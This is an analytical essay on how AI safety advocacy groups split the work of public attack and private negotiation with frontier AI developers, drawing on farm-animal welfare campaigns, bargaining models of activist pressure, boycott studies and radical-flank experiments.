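# Public attack and private negotiation in AI safety advocacy: how the roles are divided and when the division works

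## The two roles and who plays them in AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including human extinction. Some advocates try to change the conduct of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of these advocates attack a developer in public, while others negotiate with it or with officials who have power over it. Older movements have combined the two approaches for decades, and both appear in the British dispute over farmed chickens.

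In February 2026 eight hospitality companies with 18 brands between them, including KFC and Nando's, left the Better Chicken Commitment, a 2017 pledge to improve the lives of chickens reared for meat. According to Foodservice Footprint's *The battle for the future of chicken welfare*, the campaign group The Humane League accused them of "welfare washing". Its British branch, The Humane League UK, also reported protests outside KFC's flagship store. Compassion in World Farming wanted the companies back in the pledge too, but it works with them. "We don't stand on the outside", its food business manager Dan McAlpine told Foodservice Footprint. It offers companies more time for the hardest part, the switch to slower-growing breeds, and introduces buyers to suppliers of those breeds. In 2020 one of its staff called KFC "a shining example of leadership".

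The Humane League acts here as a campaigner, a person or group that criticises a company in public so that the company is worse off if it doesn't change. Compassion acts as a negotiator, a person or group that settles terms with a company. Negotiators need not be advocates; a legislator, a public official or an evaluator that tests a company's products can also fill the role. There is a division of labour whenever different actors do the attacking and the negotiating, whether or not anybody planned it. Animal advocates call these roles the "bad cop" and the "good cop". Thorbjørn Schiønning, a co-founder of the animal-protection group Anima International, says the bad cop makes a demand and threatens a campaign if the company refuses. He describes the good cop as someone who knows the subject in depth and helps the company change, but has limited power to make it do so.

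Few organisations play only one of these roles. Compassion in World Farming's *Summary of USA strategy* (2015) sets out two tracks, direct work with companies and "market sensitization". The second track included a film, made with a chicken farmer turned whistle-blower, that exposed conditions at the American producer Perdue. A year earlier, in Animal Charity Evaluators' *Conversation with Leah Garces, Executive Director of Compassion in World Farming USA*, Garcés described the group's awards to companies as the "pull" and pressure from consumers as the "push". The Humane League also meets with companies. Open Philanthropy's *How the Open Wing Alliance has helped free hundreds of millions* opens with one of the League's executives across the table from managers of the French retailer Carrefour. The League told Animal Charity Evaluators in an interview that it was often "playing good cop"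 in the international Open Wing Alliance, while in the United States it took aggressive actions that most other groups would not. After the February walkout, Compassion in World Farming and The Humane League signed the same open letter, together with the RSPCA, according to Public Sector Catering's *NGOs call out companies for backtracking on Better Chicken Commitments* (2026).

### Four distinctions

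Words like "radical" and "moderate", or "outside" and "inside", bundle several differences together. At least four of them can vary independently.

Pressure on a company is public or private depending on who can see it, and hostile or friendly depending on whether it threatens or rewards the company. In the American campaigns against battery cages for hens, advocates applied friendly pressure in public by buying advertisements in the grocery trade press to compliment companies on their new policies. They also applied unfriendly pressure in private by trying to meet each target before a campaign and show it what they had planned, and in many cases the company gave in at that point. Both examples come from Open Philanthropy's *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?*, an account by the campaigns' main funder.

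The size of an organisation's demand is also separate from its tone, so the louder organisation can have the smaller demand. A restaurant chain that gives The Humane League everything it asks for on breeds and cages will still sell chicken and eggs. PauseAI, a network of local groups that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, asks for far more. Its *Theory of Change* calls for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Yet the organisers of its British chapter, in *One year of PauseAI UK*, describe their tone as more measured than that of a typical advocacy group.

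The counterpart may be the company or the state. Political scientists call it private politics when activists try to change a company's conduct by pressing the company directly instead of going through government. Despite the name, private politics is often very noisy, as when activists picket a head office. The choice of counterpart depends partly on what a company could concede by itself. PauseAI expects no developer or country to stop alone while rivals continue, so it mainly targets governments and seeks a treaty, though it also targets the few firms that supply the whole industry with chips. Stop the AI Race, which marched in San Francisco in March 2026, took a demand to the developers that addresses the same difficulty. According to *Stop AI march*, by the novelist Robin Sloan, who took part, the group wants each chief executive to commit publicly to pausing if every other major developer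 credibly does the same.

Evidence about one of these differences is weak evidence about the others. If a road blockade annoys the public, for example, people may object to the tactic but still support the demand.

### Planned and unplanned divisions

The American cage-free campaigns came close to a planned division. Most of the major farm-animal groups agreed, for the first time, to press a single issue. They cooperated with companies wherever they could and campaigned against those that refused to adopt a policy or to meet. Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) split $3 million among four groups and funded both The Humane League and Compassion's American branch. By the time Open Philanthropy published its account, the campaigns had won pledges from more than 200 companies, though it conceded that many of these may have been inevitable after the first few.

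AI safety has no such orderly arrangement. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from November 2025, describes a field that has split through quarrels. StopAI began when its founders wanted to break the law in protest and PauseAI's leaders would not allow it. ControlAI, which lobbies legislators, devotes more than 500 words of its strategy to criticising Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety work. A developer may still respond to the combined pressure. But the presence of both harsh and mild groups in a field does not prove that anyone planned the division, and in AI safety it was mostly unplanned.

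Schiønning prefers that one organization play both good cop and bad cop, an approach he calls "fair cop". His example is a large retailer that quietly narrowed its cage-free promise. His group wrote to the retailer for about nine months, with 42 messages in the main thread. It was polite at first, then warned plainly that the breach could become public, and the retailer eventually restored the original promise. He thinks neither a pure good cop nor a pure bad cop would have succeeded, because the work took both patience and pressure. He may be right about that retailer, but this is a single case and he was involved in it.

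### Who does what in AI safety

The table sorts twelve organisations by their main work. Such groups change quickly, and Transformer's descriptions of StopAI and ControlAI are nearly a year old. The entries from The Midas Project down give only the broad role each organisation is known for.

| Organisation | In public | In meetings or by agreement | Main counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PauseAI | Protests, articles, events | Volunteers write to politicians and meet them | Governments |
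| PauseAI US | Demonstrations, media work | Constituents lobby their representatives | US Congress |
| StopAI | Civil disobedience, including blocked office doors | No known talks | Developers, chiefly OpenAI |
| Stop the AI Race | Marches | No known talks | Developers' chief executives |
| ControlAI | Advertising; no demonstrations | Seeks legislators' signatures and support | Legislators |
| The Midas Project | Tracks developers' promises and publicises breaches | Little | Developers |
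| Encode | Argues for AI bills, criticises developers | Works with legislators on bills | US legislators |
| Future of Life Institute | Open letters, grades for developers' safety practices | Lobbies on policy | Governments and developers |
| METR | Publishes evaluations of what models can do | Tests models by arrangement | Developers |
| Apollo Research | Publishes research on deceptive behaviour in models | Tests models by arrangement | Developers |
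| UK AI Security Institute | Publishes research | Tests models, some before release | Developers, on behalf of the UK government |
| CeSIA (French Center for AI Safety) | Public education and appeals | Briefs officials | French and European policymakers |

Several of these groups appear in both middle columns because they play both roles. PauseAI US lists its three areas of work as media, local volunteer groups and grassroots lobbying. Its *PauseCon US* programme for 2026 combined meetings with congressional offices and a later demonstration outside the Capitol.

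PauseAI UK's work is the most fully documented. In August 2025 it published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, that accused Google DeepMind of failing to keep its safety commitments. In December it helped to organise a parliamentary debate, sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Iqbal Mohamed, one of the MPs who used its notes, later tabled an amendment the group had proposed to a cyber-security bill. In February 2026 it marched past OpenAI's London office. The group works on a modest scale. Its organisers count about 20 volunteers who give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and they recall two MPs and one peer attending their film screening in Parliament.

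Even so, lobbying an MP is not negotiating in the sense defined above, because it settles nothing with Google DeepMind, though the MP may later reach a settlement with the company. No organisation in the table does for an AI developer quite what Compassion does for a restaurant chain. The evaluators come closest, but the developer largely sets the terms of their access. Much of the negotiator's role in AI therefore falls to people in public office, who want many other things from the same companies.

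### From private work to public campaigning

The AI safety field began by working in private, partly by choice. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts that its early members feared publicity would set off the race they wanted to prevent. The fear had some basis, because Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned of the danger, was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI. Public appeals also had a small potential audience, since few people outside the field took the risk seriously. Researchers took jobs at AI developers, in government and at think tanks.

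Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits that work with contributing to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the UK institute, and the testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act. The gains have proved easy to reverse. President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its Act.

In 2023 Holly Elmore, a former animal-welfare activist who now leads PauseAI US, argued that AI safety should add an "outside game", meaning pressure from outside the system one wants to change, to its "inside game" of working within that system. She argued that the field had only an inside game because AI risk had seemed too strange for public campaigns, and that ChatGPT had just changed that. Polls that year found that large majorities of Americans favoured going slowly on AI. She expected public pressure to make the existing private work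 easier, because companies that had to reassure a worried public would have a reason to let evaluators in, and politicians with worried constituents could stand up to industry lobbyists. She also thought that people who worked inside the companies, or depended on them for a salary, had already become too friendly to them.

The common objection was that rude campaigners would make AI developers less willing to deal with other safety advocates. Elmore answered with an example from animal advocacy, where one group had celebrated an investment by the meat producer Tyson in a cultivated-meat company while The Humane League was attacking Tyson online. The example shows that a company can distinguish between friendly and hostile groups, but not that AI developers will, and in 2023 there was almost no experience to judge by. She admitted a worse danger, that AI risk would become a partisan cause,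 and had no real remedy beyond a broad coalition. The writer Anton Leicht rejects that remedy. He told Transformer that the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and he worries that a badly run popular movement would ruin both.

Others in 2023 wanted to borrow more selectively, and several told Elmore that they hoped to build "a Humane League for AI", which would seek voluntary reforms from developers without mass protest. The appeal is understandable. Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) counts more than 3,400 companies with cage-free commitments, and credits such campaigns with much of the rise in the cage-free share of American hens from 10% to 46%. Elmore replied that The Humane League itself holds protests, and that it works alongside groups such as Direct Action Everywhere,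 whose members break into farms at night. She thought developers had little reason to sign voluntary pledges until a sceptical public made signing worthwhile.

The Humane League's later experience supports her on the order of events. Archer-Zeff and Chappell-Bates (2026), in *THL UK's reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum*, concede that their organisation was wrong to apply its cage-free model directly to chickens reared for meat. The egg campaign had decades of public advocacy behind it and compulsory labels on the box, while the chicken campaign had neither. In the group's January 2026 survey of 754 people in Britain, 83% said that chicken welfare mattered to what they bought, but only 37% said they had heard of the problem with fast-growing breeds, and the authors think even that figure is too high. A method that did not carry over from eggs to meat in one country is unlikely to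 carry over to AI without major changes.

Public campaigning has grown since then from almost nothing, though turnout is still small for movements that hope to frighten companies of this size. PauseAI says its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and by May 2024 it was coordinating protests in thirteen countries. Hunger strikes outside developers' offices followed in 2025. In early 2025 PauseAI UK's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. Its march in February 2026, held jointly with a group concerned about AI's present harms, drew about 300 by its own rough count and 500 by its partner's. A month later, Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people in a city where many people work on AI.

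Some of the field's best-known insiders have moved the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who spent years treating mass persuasion as a distraction, now seek public support, and Soares spoke at the San Francisco march. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by the end of July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories were publicly asking a government to restrain the companies they still worked for.

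## How public attack makes a company willing to bargain

A company will negotiate only if it believes that refusing would hurt it more than settling, and that a settlement would bring some relief. A march or a hostile open letter can embarrass a company without giving it any reason to negotiate. Economists have studied this problem since the early 2000s, mostly with environmental campaigns in mind.

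David Baron of Stanford University introduced the idea of private politics. *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001) traced an activist's influence to the possibility that the public will support the activist's cause. A small group can therefore influence a large company if managers think customers might join in. Baron's later paper, *Private Politics* (2003), modeled the contest for public support, the consumer's decision whether to boycott, the bargaining that ends the boycott, and the arrangement the two sides live under afterwards.

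### The campaign as an offer

Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2007, treat a campaign as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The activist group picks a company and makes a demand, for example that its overseas factories pay a living wage. It promises a reward if the company agrees and threatens harm if it refuses. The reward may be praise, a seal of approval or a promise to leave the company alone. The company concedes when

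profit after conceding + reward ≥ profit from present conduct − harm.

The company concedes when the reward for conceding and the harm it avoids are together worth at least as much as what it gives up. The authors compare this to extortion because the company ends up worse off than before the campaign whether or not it concedes.

Campaigners first choose a target, which isn't always the company that behaves worst. A good target is likely to give in, easy to harm and able to change at low cost. Most of the paper's examples come from the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an American environmental group. RAN chose Ford over General Motors for its climate campaign, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford had one prominent brand to attack, while General Motors sold cars under nine names. Other groups were already campaigning against Ford, which had also just broken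 a promise on the fuel economy of its larger vehicles. Ford was also a more attractive target because its chairman, Bill Ford, had a record of sympathy with environmental causes.

Singling out one company also makes it easier for the public to take part, because a motorist can switch to another brand of petrol much more easily than stop buying petrol.

Campaigns rely more on threats than on praise. Baron and Diermeier explain this partly by the fact that a group has to deliver a reward only if the company concedes, and harm only if it refuses. The group can therefore threaten great harm to a company that will probably concede, and expect not to have to carry it out. In the paper's worked example, the ratio of reward to harm is (1 − p)β / pα, where p is the chance that the company is the kind that responds to pressure, α is the cost of delivering rewards and β is the cost of delivering harm.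 If the two costs are equal and p is 0.8, the threatened harm is four times the promised reward. If p is 0.5, the harm and reward are equal. It is also often hard to make praise valuable to a company. RAN doubted that its praise would help a company, or that other companies would change their conduct in the hope of earning it.

A group also needs money and persistence to make its threats credible. RAN expected a campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year, out of an annual budget of $2 million to $2.5 million. It campaigned against two Mitsubishi companies over tropical timber for eight years, even though much change seemed unlikely from early on. Such persistence can help in later campaigns, because the next company will have heard about it. Activist groups run many campaigns while most companies face only a few, so the groups can build a reputation for following through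 more easily than companies can.

The promise to stop is harder to make credible. According to Baron and Diermeier, a company does better to fight from the start if it expects the group to follow a victory by raising its demand to the most the company can bear. If the group can bind itself not to exploit a victory, it asks for less and a responsive company settles without a fight. The same problem affects companies that would like to improve before anyone attacks them. In the worked example, a voluntary change less than half the size of the one a campaign would demand is enough to satisfy the group, which avoids the expense and risk of campaigning. But the company will make that change only if it trusts the group to leave it alone afterwards. Even if the group can be trusted, Baron and Diermeier concede that another activist could still attack.

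Companies have replies other than yes and no. They can fight the campaign by defending their record to customers and staff, and Baron and Diermeier give the campaign's chance of success against such resistance as

θh / (θh + f),

where θ is public sympathy for the campaign, h the threatened harm and f the effort the company puts into fighting. When θh and f are equal the campaign has an even chance. Doubling public sympathy raises the chance to two in three if the company's effort stays the same, though the company may respond by fighting harder. Three American banks faced RAN over the projects they financed, and each answered differently. Citigroup held out for three years, JP Morgan Chase for one, and Bank of America gave in immediately.

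A company may also try to look like a bad target by suing regulators or fighting every shareholder resolution, so that activists conclude it will never yield. Baron and Diermeier point out that this can make companies behave worse than they otherwise would, since those inclined to settle have the most to gain from seeming stubborn. An attack on one developer or retailer may therefore make another less willing to negotiate, even if it had been open to talks.

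### What a company will pay for peace

The basic version of that model assumes that a company is certain to be harmed if it refuses and certain to get relief if it concedes. Real companies can't be sure of either. A simpler condition allows for this uncertainty. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the published models.

Let H be the harm a campaign would do to the company. Let q0 be the chance that the company suffers that harm if it refuses the demand, and q1 the chance that it suffers the harm even though it concedes. Let C be the cost of the concession. A company that refuses expects to lose q0 × H. One that concedes loses C for certain and can still expect to lose q1 × H. Conceding is the cheaper course when

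C < (q0 − q1)H.

Suppose a campaign would cost the company $100 million and has a 60% chance of happening if the company refuses to concede. The expected loss from refusing is $60 million. If conceding cuts the chance to 10%, the expected loss falls to $10 million, so the company will pay up to $50 million for the settlement. If conceding cuts the chance only to 50%, the company will pay no more than $10 million.

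| Situation | H | q0 | q1 | Most the company will pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conceding nearly ends the danger | $100 million | 0.6 | 0.1 | $50 million |
| Conceding barely reduces the danger | $100 million | 0.6 | 0.5 | $10 million |
| The campaign would do twice the harm, and conceding barely helps | $200 million | 0.6 | 0.5 | $20 million |
| An attack is likelier whatever the company does | $100 million | 0.9 | 0.8 | $10 million |
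| Conceding attracts new demands | $100 million | 0.6 | 0.65 | Nothing |

Doubling the harm raises the company's limit by $10 million, while getting the campaigners to stand down after a settlement raises it by $40 million without any increase in harm. In the fourth row, the campaigners have become more determined regardless of what the company does, so the company isn't willing to pay any more.

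This is why a negotiator needs influence over q1. Campaigners can supply the threat by themselves, but the negotiator is offering the company a lower risk after the deal than before it. If campaigners will attack regardless, the negotiator has little to offer except expertise. Who can call off an attack, and how, is a separate problem.

Expertise can still help by lowering C, as when Compassion in World Farming finds suppliers for a restaurant chain or allows it more time. But negotiating skill alone cannot win some demands. If H is $100 million and q0 is 0.6, the company won't make a concession costing $70 million, even if the negotiator can guarantee that no attacks will follow. To get a deal, advocates would have to increase the threat or ask for less.

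The condition assumes that managers can estimate the chances and care only about the company's money. But campaigners often criticise executives by name, and executives may mind that more than a small fall in profit. The condition also treats C, the cost of conceding, as fixed, though it can depend heavily on whether rivals concede too.

### When a group attacks and when it partners

So far, the same group has both threatened and settled. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron 2012) splits these roles between a confrontational activist group, which threatens a campaign, and a cooperative one, which offers a company expertise or a good reputation. In its model, one company cares only about profit and the other already accepts some social responsibility. The more the confrontational group threatens, the harder the two companies compete to partner with the cooperative group.

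Which company gets the partnership depends on how strong the threat is. If the companies would rather endure a campaign than accept the confrontational group's demand, the cooperative group partners with the responsible company and the other group attacks the profit-maximiser. If the threat is strong enough that both companies would give in, the cooperative group has no preference between them. This offers an explanation for why the companies with friendly partners often seem to be those that needed them least, since outsiders see a fight only when the threat wasn't enough to make the companies give in.

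Baron also concludes that the cooperative group has a reason to help pay for its rival's campaign, because a stronger threat gets the cooperative group better terms. The same idea underlies one form of the radical flank effect, the change a more extreme group makes to a moderate group's position.

*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (2016) tested this model in an online experiment about internet privacy. Participants played one of two companies that tracked people online, or one of two activist groups. PrivacyPlus could endorse one company in return for better privacy protection, and Stryker threatened to hack whichever company PrivacyPlus left out. The more harm Stryker could do, the more the companies offered PrivacyPlus. The company that already had a basic privacy policy offered less than its rival but was still more likely to win the endorsement, because the participants playing PrivacyPlus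 favoured it. Participants on the cooperative side also gave money to Stryker's campaign, and gave more when they cared about what both groups achieved together.

These results support the bargaining logic, but the experiment's rules guaranteed the most doubtful point, that PrivacyPlus's endorsement would protect the chosen company from Stryker (q1 was zero in the condition above). The researchers say they meant to measure behaviour within the theory, not to test the theory.

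Protection is less consistent in real disputes, as the same paper's examples show. The animal-rights group PETA worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years, during which the Animal Rights Militia, an extremist group, damaged two of the company's restaurants in California. PETA ended its truce in 2009 over how the chickens were slaughtered and launched a campaign called "McCruelty". Staples, an office-supplies chain, agreed to work with Greenpeace on monitoring a paper supplier accused of deforestation, but RAN still protested at its shops. The paper argues that pressure from RAN made Greenpeace a more appealing partner. That may be so, but Staples could also have concluded that a partnership with one environmental group gives limited protection from another.

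A different model gives reasons to doubt that a mixture of attackers and partners is always best. *The Informational Role of Non-Governmental Organizations to Induce Self-Regulation* (Glachant and Moineville, 2012) models groups that influence companies only by publishing information. A group can act as a "good cop" by reporting good conduct or as a "bad cop" by reporting bad conduct. Its budget limits the chance that it will discover and publicise what any one company does. Customers, employees or investors reward or punish companies according to what they have heard, and guess how the companies they have heard nothing about behave.

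Whether praise or criticism works better depends on the group's budget. When a group can expose few companies, the public expects most of them to behave badly, so a company gains a lot from being named as an exception. When the group can expose many, the public assumes that a company it has heard nothing about is probably behaving well, so the fear of exposure has more effect. The two approaches work equally well when the budget buys a two-in-three chance of disclosure. According to the model's equations, praise induces about 38% of companies to improve at a one-in-two chance, while criticism induces none. At a nine-in-ten chance, the figures are 72% for praise and 89% for criticism.

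In Glachant and Moineville's model, several groups with equal means all settle on the same approach, either praise or criticism, and they can get stuck praising when criticism would work better. This doesn't contradict Baron's result, because no group in the model makes a demand or calls off an attack. But it does mean that having both kinds of group in a field is no advantage by itself. Any advantage has to come from bargaining, where one group's threat raises the value of what the other can offer.

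### Evidence from boycotts and shareholder votes

Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examines why some companies give in to boycotts. It covers boycotts of large, publicly traded companies that five American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* quotes an account by the business school at Northwestern University, where King is a professor of management, that 53 of the 144 companies in the sample (about 37%) conceded.

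King argues that a boycott threatens a company's reputation as well as its sales, and that much of the threat comes from media coverage. Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research summarises his work as finding that the most successful boycotts win the most coverage, typically by targeting a single well-known company. Such boycotts also cause larger falls in the share price. King told the Kellogg School of Management that established organisations are much better at getting coverage, probably because journalists already know them. RAN also attacked its target's reputation, with up to 100 demonstrations on a single day. It avoided the word "boycott" because it found lost sales too hard to prove.

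The 37% covers only boycotts that newspapers reported, so it is not the success rate of public pressure in general. Newspapers are more likely to report big boycotts, so the sample probably leaves out many feeble ones that achieved nothing. It is also biased in the other direction, because a company that gives in to a private warning never faces a boycott. Some of the most effective threats are therefore missing, as the theory predicts. The figure also dates from before social media crowded the news with calls to boycott. King has since suggested that companies might now do better to "wait it out". If many managers agree, campaigners will need to show that they can keep up the pressure.

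Some effects of pressure come years after a campaign. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. The study recorded the boycotts each company faced and whether the company then set up a board committee on social responsibility or began to publish a social responsibility report. It measured how receptive each company was by how the company handled proposals on social issues from its own shareholders. A company can ask the US securities regulator for permission to exclude such a proposal, put it to a vote, or agree to the request so that the shareholders withdraw it.

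Companies that activists attacked more often were more likely to set up committees and publish reports, and companies that had done so became more receptive to later challenges. McDonnell and colleagues think companies adopt these measures to defend themselves but end up helping their critics. A report gives outsiders information about the company and promises they can hold it to, while a committee makes someone inside the company responsible for paying attention to their concerns.

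Nike is the main example. For years it answered complaints about sweatshops by pointing out that it didn't own the factories. After protests at more than 40 universities it had contracts with, the company adopted a code of conduct for the factories in 1999 and audited them more than 600 times over the next five years. In 2001 it began issuing an annual responsibility report and created a board committee with four independent directors. It went on to concede to all but two of the social proposals its shareholders submitted over two decades.

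This suggests that campaigners can create the people and procedures that negotiators later deal with, which is encouraging for the division of labour. But the researchers didn't assign boycotts at random, so companies that were about to change anyway may have attracted more of them. Agreeing to a shareholder's request also often costs a company much less than changing how it makes a product. Shareholder requests can still lead to product changes, however. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) describes a 2011 resolution asking McDonald's to replace its foam cups, which failed but drew enough votes to get the company's attention. Within two years, its American restaurants were using paper cups.

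### Old-growth timber and cage-free eggs

RAN's campaign against logging in old-growth forests is the clearest case of activists taking a threat from one company to the next. Few consumers knew the logging companies' names, which made the companies hard to hurt, so RAN went after their customers. The photocopying chain Kinko's quickly agreed to stop buying products made from old-growth timber. RAN then turned to Home Depot, which Baron and Diermeier describe as the largest and fastest-growing home-improvement chain, with a strong brand. After a two-year campaign, Home Depot announced in 1999 that it would phase out wood from endangered forests by 2002.

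RAN next targeted Home Depot's rival, Lowe's. RAN had data showing that women made most decisions about home remodelling and were more sympathetic to its cause, and it knew that Lowe's catered to them. It prepared advertisements aimed at women, but Lowe's agreed before any ran, presumably because Home Depot's experience had made the threat believable. The loss of several large customers threatened part of the timber company Boise Cascade's market, and it agreed to stop logging in old-growth forests.

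This sequence matches the theory closely, but that may be weak evidence for the theory, since Baron and Diermeier chose the case to illustrate their model. It is also a history of agreements to phase things out, which matter only if the companies followed through. Still, the case shows how a group with a budget of a couple of million dollars a year could influence far larger companies. *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016) describes a general shift in which campaigns aimed at suppliers and customers made many companies vulnerable that activists had previously found too difficult to attack. More companies then began to regulate themselves, some in partnership with activist groups.

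Companies under threat can also choose whom to settle with, or set the terms themselves. When campaigners backed the Forest Stewardship Council's certification scheme, the American timber industry founded its own, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, with help from several non-profit groups. More than 90% of the members of the industry's association took part. Citigroup and three other banks responded to RAN's finance campaign with the Equator Principles, a set of standards for the projects they funded. A decade later, 80 banks in 34 countries had adopted them. Such standards may do real good, but they also let a company relieve some of the pressure on terms it helped set. Campaigners who make a company willing to settle may therefore find that it settles with someone less demanding.

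The cage-free egg campaigns are a larger test, with a better measure of what companies delivered. Many companies gave in after only a private warning, much as Lowe's did, and there are now thousands of pledges.

The share of hens that are cage-free is a better measure of whether companies kept their commitments than the number of commitments made. That number can rise without any hens leaving cages. The cage-free share of American hens has risen to 46%, which suggests that many companies kept their commitments, but it doesn't show which ones met their own deadlines. Someone also has to monitor companies after they sign, or they may quietly narrow their promises, as Schiønning's retailer did.

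The British chicken campaign, which has gone much worse, helps explain why the egg campaigns worked. Switching to slower-growing breeds makes C high, and the harm from a campaign is probably smaller because so few shoppers know about the problem. Each of the eight companies that withdrew in February 2026 had presumably decided that the protests would cost it less than switching breeds. A company repeats that calculation whenever it has to pay to keep its promise, so the threat of protests has to be there each time.

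### Lyon's two warnings

Thomas Lyon of the University of Michigan, who edited a book on "good cop" and "bad cop" environmental groups, warns in Resources that a company can suffer for being cooperative, because activists have learned that a company that signals a desire to change is an attractive target. They may promise to leave it alone once it improves, but they have a reason to keep that promise only if the improvement makes other companies more attractive targets. Lyon thinks the company must either accept a continuing series of demands or earn a reputation for never giving way, because a position between the two is hard to maintain.

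In the last row of the table above, conceding raises the risk of attack from 60% to 65%, so the company shouldn't pay anything for a settlement. It would need $5 million in compensation to accept even a concession that cost it nothing. RAN's treatment of Ford suggests that this worry is realistic.

McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue in *Taking Aim* that activists most often target the most receptive and the most resistant companies, and leave neutral ones alone. If they are right, a reputation for stubbornness protects a company less than Lyon supposes, and a company may do best by being neutral. In both accounts, a receptive company can expect more demands. This makes negotiation harder, because negotiators need companies to believe that agreeing will reduce the pressure on them.

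Lyon also warns that when effective regulation is within reach, campaigns for voluntary change may draw political effort away from it. A law can bind every company in an industry, while a private deal binds only those that sign. But if industry lobbying has blocked regulation, private deals may be the only progress available. In an older example he gives, American environmental groups began suing polluters and regulators, which unintentionally led industry and government to prefer voluntary agreements, partly because these gave the groups less to sue over.

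*A Theory of NGO Activism* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2016) models a regulator that an industry can sway by lobbying, and finds that opposition from activists can make the regulator less vulnerable to that influence. By the paper's count, American companies spent more than $36 billion on lobbying between 2002 and 2014, while non-profit groups spent $2.3 billion. But the benefit depends on activists opposing the right projects. In 1995 Greenpeace fought Shell's plans for disposing of the Brent Spar, an oil platform, after estimating that it held 5,000 tons of oil when the real figure was about 50. Shell gave way, and the option it chose under pressure turned out to be worse than the one regulators had approved.

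A company that has conceded may also come to support wider rules, since it now bears a cost that its competitors don't. After Citigroup settled with RAN, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to telephone RAN's next two targets, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and urge them to make similar changes, and RAN accepted. Prince offered to lobby rivals, not Congress, but the same motive could lead a company to lobby for a law. Whether a private deal weakens the case for a law probably depends on what the negotiator asks for. A settlement that commits the company to support regulation, or at least to stop opposing it, answers much of Lyon's objection, but the objection is stronger if the settlement lets the company tell legislators the problem is solved.

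## How a harsher critic changes the standing of a moderate one

A moderate group can gain from a harsher one in two ways. People may compare the two, decide that the moderate one is reasonable, and give it money or sign its petitions. A company may dislike both groups but prefer to deal with the moderate one, even if public opinion has not changed. But the moderate group can lose if people blame it for what the harsher group does. Researchers call the gains positive radical flank effects and the losses negative ones. Most of their studies are about the public's response, although a negotiator cares at least as much about the company's.

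### Donations to civil rights groups

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term in 1984, in an article on how American civil rights organisations raised money between 1957 and 1970. A popular view held that Black radicals had done the movement more harm than good. Haines tested it against donations to seven major organisations, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). He measured "exogenous income", or outside financial support. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of Haines's later book, lists the sources of this income, including churches, labour unions, foundations, corporations and the government.

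Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate organisations such as the NAACP as more radical ones became prominent, so the figures show no white backlash. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, counts Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference among the radicals in its summary of his work, so the label evidently depends on which other groups are active. Since the donors included corporations and government, some of the increase may have come from executives and officials who wanted someone they could deal with.

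The figures can't show how much of the increase the radicals caused. Much else was changing in American politics in those years, and a moderate group's success can also lead others to become radical. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) points out that a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention.

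### Radical tactics and radical aims

To separate cause from effect, Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 participants and one on climate change with 1,656. Everyone read about two campaign groups. The researchers varied whether the first group had moderate or radical aims and whether it used peaceful or radical tactics. The second group was moderate, and its description stayed the same.

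In the animal experiment, the radical tactics included blocking traffic and throwing blood and entrails over meat trucks, and some activists advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The radical aims were to end all human use of animals for food and to end all use of fossil fuels within a year.

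Participants supported the moderate group more when the harsher group used radical tactics. Average support for it rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate one. Both gains are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. The harsher group lost much more. In the animal experiment, support for it fell from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times what the moderate group gained.

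The first group's aims made little difference to support for the moderate group, as the averages for each version show.

| Version of the first group | Support for the moderate animal group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate aims, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
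| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics seem to have helped the moderate group less when the group using them also had radical aims. The gain fell from 0.42 points to 0.05 in the animal experiment and roughly halved in the climate experiment. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this may be chance. The possibility still matters for AI, where the groups that break the law also tend to have the most sweeping demands.

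Simpson and colleagues think the moderate group looked less radical by comparison, so participants identified with it more and then supported it more. But they measured these steps without manipulating them, so participants may instead have identified with the group because they already supported it. The researchers found no sign in either experiment that radical tactics reduced support for the wider cause.

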